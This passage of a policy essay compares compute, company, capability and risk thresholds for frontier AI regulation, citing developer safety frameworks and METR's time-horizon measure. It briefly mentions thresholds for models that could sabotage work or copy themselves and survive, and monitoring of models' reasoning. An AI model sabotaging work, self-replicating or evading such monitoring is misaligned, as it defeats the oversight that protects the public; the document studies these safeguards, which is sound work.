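Both counts probably leave out many models that a regulator would have to consider. Epoch AI counts only models that are publicly known and notable, for example because they are highly cited or widely used, and smaller models often don't qualify. When it published the forecast, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had compute estimates. It therefore warns that for limits 100 to 1,000 times below the frontier, the true total could be four or more times its projection. If the largest run used 10^29 FLOP, a limit of 10^26 would be about that far below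 it, so the median scenario could mean more than 900 models by 2030. Epoch AI also counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count once. The total would be higher under a law that treats each released version as a model.

The EU has few people to examine these models. The Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026, and the unit that evaluates models for it has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit did not grow, Kumar and Manning's forecast would give it between three and eight models per employee by the end of 2028. Many of the older models will be out of use by then, and a company can reuse much of its paperwork from one model to the next. But providers of ordinary models would also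 have more reason to contest the presumption of systemic risk. They would have to argue about their models' capabilities, so a compute threshold that now spares regulators from testing models may eventually require them to judge hundreds of test results.

### Dangerous ability below the limit

A compute threshold can also miss the models it is meant to catch. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for an ability by g each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take C / g^t after t years. The table applies this formula to an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP. Its last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could complete the training run in 100 days, using Epoch AI's assumption of 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip.

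| Yearly reduction | Time until the ability takes 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after three years | H100s for a 100-day run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,000 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 860 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 110 |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 6 |

The same run takes about 23,000 H100s today. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that now requires training compute exactly at California's limit would require less than the EU's limit in about two years. If it falls sixteenfold each year, a single server could reproduce that ability after three years.

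Some of these rates are much better supported than others. Threefold is Epoch AI's central estimate. Its report on compute thresholds calls the pace "not well-determined" and gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year for existing estimates. The necessary compute would halve every 14 months at the slow end of that range and every five months at the fast end. Sixfold is the top of the rounded range that Epoch AI uses elsewhere. Sixteenfold is far outside that rounded range and is best read as a stress test.

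A faster rate still deserves consideration because the compute needed to reproduce an old ability, which is what matters for a safety threshold, may fall faster than the compute needed to reach a new one. Most of the gain at the frontier comes from finding new methods, while a company two years behind can copy methods that already work and train on data from a stronger model. However, an improvement that helps large runs may do less for small ones. A small model also has fewer parameters in which to store facts, so skills that depend on broad knowledge may be harder to fit into one than skills that depend on reasoning. Over three years, rates of 1.8 and 6 times a year lead to compute requirements that differ by a factor of 37, so no regulator can currently predict within an order of magnitude how much compute a dangerous ability will take in 2029.

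Inference compute adds to the problem because laws count only the operations used to make the model. If the exchange of training compute for inference compute described in the previous section also works in reverse, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below California's limit, could match one trained with 2 × 10^26 by using ten times as much compute on every answer. A company with millions of users could hardly afford to pay for that extra compute on every answer. Someone planning a single attack may need only a few thousand good answers, so cost would be much less of an obstacle. However, additional attempts help most when there is a way to recognise the right answer, and they cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

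Distillation transfers some of a large model's ability to a small one by training the small model on the large one's outputs. Suppose a student model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, training the student takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^13, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if both count toward the student's total, as the AI Act's recital on synthetic data implies, that total is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold. It excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which may be hundreds of times larger.

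California's text is less clear on this point. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which would cover a fine-tuned version of a large model but probably not a new model merely trained on the large one's answers. New York's original bill would have closed part of this gap with its clause on distilled models. The Commission's guidelines also partly address it. According to Technology's Legal Edge, they treat a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from met the test. The variant then falls under the Act's lighter duties, but this does not by itself make it a model with systemic risk.

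The laws also differ in what a regulator can do about a dangerous model below the limit. In the EU, the Commission can still classify such a model by its capabilities or impact. However, the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. A small model of 2029 with the hacking skills of a 2026 frontier model would be dangerous but no longer advanced, so the Commission might have to rely on its impact instead. California's definition has no alternative to the compute limit. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

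### Why legislators use compute anyway

One advantage of compute thresholds over any capability test is early warning. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the AI Act's recitals, providers should know before a model is complete that it will exceed the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. A regulator can therefore ask for security measures or a testing plan before there is a model to steal.

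The calculation also takes little work, because it needs only figures about chips and running time that a developer records anyway, whereas a capability test may need someone to write a biology exam and recruit virologists to mark it. The result is hard to dispute too. A company can always claim that a test exaggerates its model's skill, but it would struggle to deny three months of data centre use that appear in its power bills.

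Outsiders have a harder time checking. For models with undisclosed compute, Epoch AI searched benchmarks for scores at least as high as the weakest results among the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. This reverses the law's approach, which uses compute as a proxy for ability. As algorithms improve, the method will flag more models that reached those scores with less compute. A regulator with legal access to a company's records avoids this problem. Even a rough estimate from hardware is often good enough. Epoch AI assumes that training runs use between 20% and 60% of their chips' maximum speed, so its compute estimates can vary threefold. That equals about eight months of growth when training runs grow fivefold a year, so the uncertainty affects only models fairly close to the limit.

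The case against compute thresholds is that training compute is a poor proxy for danger and is becoming a worse one. A newer model can have less training compute than its predecessor, as was very likely true of GPT-5, and one team may use 10^26 FLOP well while another wastes half of it. A threshold also gives a developer just above it a reason to shrink the training run slightly or move some of the work into stages the law does not count, neither of which makes the model safer.

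Defenders of compute limits can answer that a first filter does not have to be accurate. Epoch AI still considers training compute a useful proxy for capabilities, because models trained with more of it do better on benchmarks. If crossing the limit leads only to a closer look, a false alarm means a few tests or a short report. This is a good answer to the complaint that a limit catches harmless models, as long as there are not too many to examine. It does not help with dangerous models below the limit, which get no closer look. A compute limit used as a filter should therefore be low and its consequences light, as in the lower tier of California's law. More expensive duties for crossing the limit create stronger pressure to raise it, which would leave more models unexamined.

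### Raising the limit

The simplest fix is to raise the threshold. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets about 18 months of growth. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the same increase offsets two and a half years. In Epoch AI's model counts, raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP delays the growth in the number of models above it by about a year, and the total still passes 100 by 2030.

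A regulator could look further ahead and set the limit at 10^28 FLOP, but it is hard to predict when such a high limit would be right. In Epoch AI's scenarios, the first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027, 2028 or 2029. A limit set there today would miss every model until then, including some with dangerous abilities. The EU's procedure suits repeated small changes better than California's, since the Commission can act without a new law. But a revision under discussion in July 2025 had not happened a year later, when frontier training compute had probably at least doubled.

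Raising the limit also exempts models that have not become any safer. Suppose the EU raised its limit to 10^26 FLOP in 2028. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year from 2026, a model just below that limit would be equivalent to one trained with about 9 × 10^26 FLOP at 2026 efficiency. That is nearly twice what Grok 4 used, and the model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose of the threshold. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise with the frontier. If it is meant to identify models that can do a particular kind of harm, it has to fall as algorithms improve, from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in three years at the central rate, and the number of models above it would grow even faster than in the forecasts. The European Commission offers one argument for the first purpose, which is that society may adapt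 to more advanced models, so abilities that seem dangerous when they first appear cause less concern later. For instance, software companies can repair flaws that AI systems find. It is less obvious how society would adapt in a few years to a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

### Tying the limit to the largest run

A relative limit, such as one covering every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, rises automatically as the largest run grows. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 models each year up to 2028. A regulator could plan its staff around that number, but Epoch AI's scenarios, which use the same factor of ten, suggest it may be harder to predict. In the median case, 11 models are within that range of the frontier in 2030, but there are only three if a couple of companies pull ahead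 and 56 if many keep up. The count depends on how concentrated the industry is, and hardly at all on how fast it grows.

Applying the rule requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers no longer publish. Using Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would now put the limit at 5 × 10^25. Using Nesov's guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest run behind 2026 models would put it at 1.3 × 10^26. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would exceed the first limit but not the second. Its developer could not tell from its own records whether the model was over the limit, because the limit would depend on a competitor's run. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce a limit once a year, which would give developers a known number to plan with, as a fixed limit does.

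The more serious objection is that a relative limit makes the misses worse. Over three years of 4.6-fold annual growth, the limit would rise 97-fold, while better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given ability 27-fold at the central rate. An ability that takes exactly the limiting amount of compute today would then take about 1/2,600 of the new limit. A relative limit may be tolerable for catching unfamiliar abilities, which will probably appear first in the largest models, but it is a poor way to control abilities already known to be dangerous.

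### Regulating companies by spending or revenue

A law can also apply to companies instead of models, placing duties on all the work of any developer whose revenue, or whose spending on AI research and computing, exceeds some amount. Such a rule does not depend on how anyone counts operations or versions. It would cover a large developer's distilled models along with their teachers, as well as models the company uses only internally. Accountants already check revenue, and a company cannot easily hide billions of dollars of spending on chips.

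California's law adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue is outside the law if it has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Among the developers the law covers, revenue determines which bear the heavier duties, including publishing a framework that applies to their frontier models. The California Legislature says the revenue test is meant to keep oversight on the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

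Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can build. A new company may raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything. Even if its sales then grew rapidly, they would count only after a delay, because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A threshold based on spending would identify such a company earlier. Spending is also more directly tied to the risk, since a developer has to pay for compute and staff whether or not it has customers.

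Falling hardware prices also weaken any test based on money. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a cluster able to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days cost about $380 million in mid-2026 and will cost about $150 million by the start of 2030. Renting the cluster for those 100 days costs only a fraction of that. Over the same period, better algorithms should allow a run of that size to produce a more capable model. A company-based rule would therefore cover today's leading developers well but would probably miss a small group that reproduces their models' abilities a few years later. If that group publishes its model's weights, its revenue and budget do not limit the harm others can do with them.

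## Capability and risk thresholds

A capability threshold avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it applies to small, efficiently trained models as well as large ones. But somebody has to decide whether a model has the dangerous capability, and tests of the strongest models are conclusive less and less often.

### The current wording

A precise capability threshold has to state what the model can do, whom it helps, what help they would have without it, and how serious the harm would be. The same explanation of a virus adds almost nothing to what a virologist can do but may add a lot for a student.

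Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets separate thresholds for existing and novel chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for existing weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain them and use them. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop one. Anthropic also has thresholds for AI systems that could sabotage important work and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

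OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

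Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first biological level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, lets each company define its own tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a company may add a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the company's model has not yet reached. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and include a safety margin.

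| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic training; replacing top specialists in work on novel weapons | No threshold | Current protections or stronger, extended to more uses for novel weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: help to experts with new threats, or production without human involvement | High: automated attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: unknown flaws found and exploited in many well-protected systems | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
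| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, and a safety case before release |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Tiers set by each company | Tiers set by each company | No further steps until the company finds the risk acceptable |

A model that could carry out major cyberattacks on its own would cross a threshold at OpenAI and probably at Google DeepMind, but not under Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind's wording also refers to expected harm, which depends on how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, and no test of the model can establish that.

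### How much the words settle

Anthropic's unusually detailed threshold for novel weapons considers a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic measures the model's help against a baseline in which only the best AI models of 2023 are available. OpenAI similarly uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its High level in biology. A fixed baseline matters because evaluators who compared each model only with its predecessor could find ten small improvements in a row without any model crossing the threshold.

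Anthropic does not give a success rate to define how well the model must replace the specialist. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to let a team build such a weapon, so evaluators have to test parts of the work, such as design problems with harmless organisms, and ask experts whether a team could put the parts together.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has fewer numbers but is easier to test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the ability to find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without human direction. Evaluators can run the model on copies of real software and check whether anyone helped it, but they still have to decide what "many" and "well-protected" mean. If a model breaks into 4 of 20 hardened programs after using $50,000 of computing on each, the definition doesn't settle whether 4 is enough or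 whether the cost matters.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One good demonstration may be enough to show that a model has a capability. To rule the capability out, evaluators have to show that nobody could elicit it, including people with better tools or more patience than they have.

A model that fails every attempt in an evaluation may still succeed for attackers who try many more times, even if they use the evaluators' methods. If a model fails all n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures, the rate could therefore be as high as about 3%, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would succeed about 30 times.

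Developers could rule out danger in weaker models by showing that they failed an easy task any dangerous model could do, such as answering questions about laboratory methods. If a model passes, the test can't rule out danger, but it doesn't establish it either, because many people who can answer questions about an experiment cannot carry it out. This leaves a grey zone of models that pass the easy test but have not been shown to be dangerous by a realistic one, and more models enter it as capabilities improve. Realistic tests can resolve some of these cases, but a laboratory study with novices takes far longer than an exam, and the developer may have a stronger model by the time the results arrive.

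In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that safety would not depend on that judgement alone.

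In the grey zone, where tests neither show a dangerous ability nor rule it out, a model gets safeguards only if the developer requires them until the ability is ruled out. Anthropic adopted this stricter rule in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. In May 2025 it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons.

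### OpenAI's three designations

OpenAI followed in July 2025 by treating ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It acknowledged in the accompanying safety report, or system card, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

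On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that it did. Astra was the first model the company placed at this level, and the only one of the three in which it claimed to have confirmed the capability.

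The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" took 25 days, and OpenAI had not prepared the response in advance. Its framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify responses to Critical capabilities or describe the tests in detail. In August 2026, OpenAI was securing its research systems, extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and revising the framework at the same time. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI still used the existing framework when it classified Astra in September.

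By November the company had added further steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI also paused some internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was willing to slow down, but it worked out much of what the Critical level required only after a model had reached it.

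Precautionary designations protect the public from false reassurance, but the safeguards they require may prove unnecessary. They also make the High label less informative, because it now covers both models shown to help novices and models for which nobody could rule this out, and the two call for different levels of concern. The dates of such designations are an imperfect measure of progress, since they may reflect a company's growing caution as well as its models' growing capability.

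### Limits on risk

A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a biological attack with 10,000 deaths. It estimates that ten people a year will seriously attempt one, and that the model raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Without safeguards,

added probability per year ≈ 10 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000

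expected harm = 1/1,000 × 10,000 deaths = 10 deaths per year

Without safeguards, the annual probability of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit, and the expected harm is ten deaths per year. If safeguards stop 95% of the attempts, the probability falls to 1 in 20,000 and the expected harm to half a death per year, so the developer may go ahead. The limit applies to the probability at a given severity because expected harm can be the same for events of very different severity. A one-in-a-million annual chance of ten million deaths also has an expected harm of ten deaths per year.

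The calculation could also be used to set a capability threshold. With ten attempts a year, a model without safeguards stays within the limit if it adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to each person's chance of success. If it adds 1 in 10,000, safeguards must stop at least 90% of attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) similarly recommends pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once that sign appears.

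The argument for risk thresholds is that they directly limit the risk of harm, which is what people care about. Two models with the same knowledge of biology are not equally dangerous if one company screens its users and the other publishes the weights. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold accounts for this difference.

The usual reply is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well. Aviation authorities have data from millions of flight-hours and from parts tested until they break. No one has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. If the developer's estimates of the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the share of attempts that get past the safeguards could each be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. The 1 in 20,000 above could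 then be anything from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 540,000. The limit of 1 in 10,000 lies well inside that range, so the estimate cannot show whether the model is acceptable.

This is a strong reason not to base a decision on such a number alone, and Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only as one input. The case against writing the number down is weaker. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have trouble judging that level or noticing when it rises. A rough estimate at least shows which assumption matters most. In the example, it might be worth spending money to find out whether the safeguards stop 95% of attempts.

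### How commitments changed near the lines

Several companies have revised their thresholds as models approached them. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint for further tests, because it no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first set, called for stronger safeguards. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold margin between tested models and the danger level after finding that its methods could not establish one. On 14 May 2025, eight days before putting its next level of security into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to withstand. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from a few employees who might steal the model.

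OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He also reported an evaluation of the argument by OpenAI's o3 model, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. OpenAI's earlier Critical level for persuasion, which he quoted, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. The EU Code requires its signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

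The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors don't.

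Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models, and now asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low.

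Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes that it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, until it matches them. A model is "highly capable" if it meets the company's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026 on the basis of expected future models. The conditions for delay are hard to satisfy. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a six-week delay substantial because only a few months often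 separate the leading American companies. With gaps that small, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead, and the second commitment does not apply if even one competitor with such a model has failed to contain the risk.

Critics saw the rewrite as a retreat. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and listed it among his reasons for doubting the company. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei answered by listing costly decisions, including strict filtering of biological content and the delay of a model called Mythos. Soon afterwards, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and that no incident had prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to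 put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up speed for safety, but they do not replace the old promise, which was meant to bind the company when it would rather go ahead. Critics still have to answer the collective action argument, because it is at least plausible that one company pausing alone would achieve little.

The rewrite added public goals and regular reports on risk. One goal was to build an internal system that finds weaknesses in the biological safeguards as effectively as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system's results with the outsiders'. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been visible, but Anthropic itself judged that it had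 been met.

### Independent grades

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking measures that at least one other company has already accepted.

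Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and reserved the right to decide whether to pause. Several measured their risk relative to competitors. This can lower standards for everyone, because each company can argue that its model adds little to the danger others have already created. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must announce the change.

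The grades assess written frameworks, which may not match how careful a company is in practice. The standard of comparison also favours older industries, which have decades of accidents to learn from. The study first appeared in late 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, so its scores may not fit the current texts. Its finding that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification is still useful. Outsiders can't tell whether such a change is a correction or a retreat unless the company publishes its reasons. Anthropic does publish them, which makes its changes easier to criticise than those of companies that explain less.

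Legislation may not make the frameworks more precise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The EU Code goes further on governance by requiring companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The median company in the study scored zero on having an executive dedicated to risk.

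### Thresholds for the whole industry

If competition keeps one company from stopping alone, a limit has to apply to its competitors as well. Both leading American developers proposed this at the end of November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let regulators block the training, internal use or release of any model whose risk they considered unacceptable. Regulators, who do not profit from the model, would then control the risk threshold, but they would have the same difficulty estimating risk.

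OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. It wants shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would rest on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

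perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Unlike "meaningful help to a novice", this is a number that a developer can compute during training.

Perplexity reveals little about any particular danger, however. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

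## Why benchmarks stop measuring the strongest models

A benchmark can measure a model only while the model passes some of its tasks and fails others. Once the best models pass nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated. Developers can no longer use it to compare those models or estimate the upper limit of their abilities, so they cannot use it to show that a model is below a capability threshold.

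Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in 14 months. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set. Errors in the original problems may have lowered the early scores, but they cannot explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points. The early scores were also not very informative, because the best model solved only two or three more problems than a model that could solve none.

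Benchmark designers can respond with harder problems, but scores on the new test are then hard to compare with scores on the old one. METR tried to avoid this with a scale that could be extended as models improved. Its measure, the time horizon, became one of the best-known indicators of AI progress, but it too reached its limit in 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR. Unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100, a time horizon has no upper limit, so METR could in principle keep the scale and add longer tasks.

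The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a program to convert data between formats takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. The longest tasks take around 30 hours. A program scores every answer.

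METR then measured how long people took to complete the tasks. Its data came from more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by people who knew the field but not the particular project. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. It used an expert's estimate for the 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite that had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded.

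Each model attempts the same tasks, usually several times. METR records whether it succeeds and ignores how long it takes. For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a stronger model, and β is how much success falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

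Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, and the natural logarithms of these odds are +1.39 and −1.39. The log-odds fall by 2.77 over the four doublings from 15 minutes to four hours, so β is 2.77 / 4, or 0.69. The curve crosses 50% halfway through those doublings, at one hour, which is the model's time horizon.

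| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the fitted curve | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 6% |

The same model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. For real models the gap can be wider. On the older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that the two figures are not independent, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

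METR's data suggest that a model does not have an even chance on every task near its 50% horizon, because it nearly always solves many of them and nearly always fails many others. Nguyen and Fithian find that a model's repeated runs on one task all have the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. This matters for misuse because retrying helps little on a task the model nearly always fails, whereas an attacker with an even chance on each of four independent attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, argues that repeated runs can reveal how an agent's risk of failure develops during a task, which a horizon curve cannot.

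### How the measure reached its ceiling

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at around 50 minutes. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As METR added newer models, the doubling time on its plot fell to about four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

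METR's tasks had not become longer as quickly as models had improved. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, it increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. Only five of the 228 tasks lasted 16 hours or longer.

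With so few tasks, one more success can more than double a model's estimated horizon. Suppose evaluators used the curve from the worked example and only five 16-hour tasks. Two successes would give a horizon of about 11 hours, three would give 24 hours, four would give 64, and five would give no upper limit. METR's calculation uses every task, which makes the estimate steadier. But results on shorter tasks can locate a horizon beyond 16 hours only if the curve keeps its assumed shape there.

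METR's confidence intervals became very wide. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a gap of about 15 months of progress if the doubling time is four months. Lee observed in April that nobody could tell whether the recent apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Mythos was the last model on the original plot.

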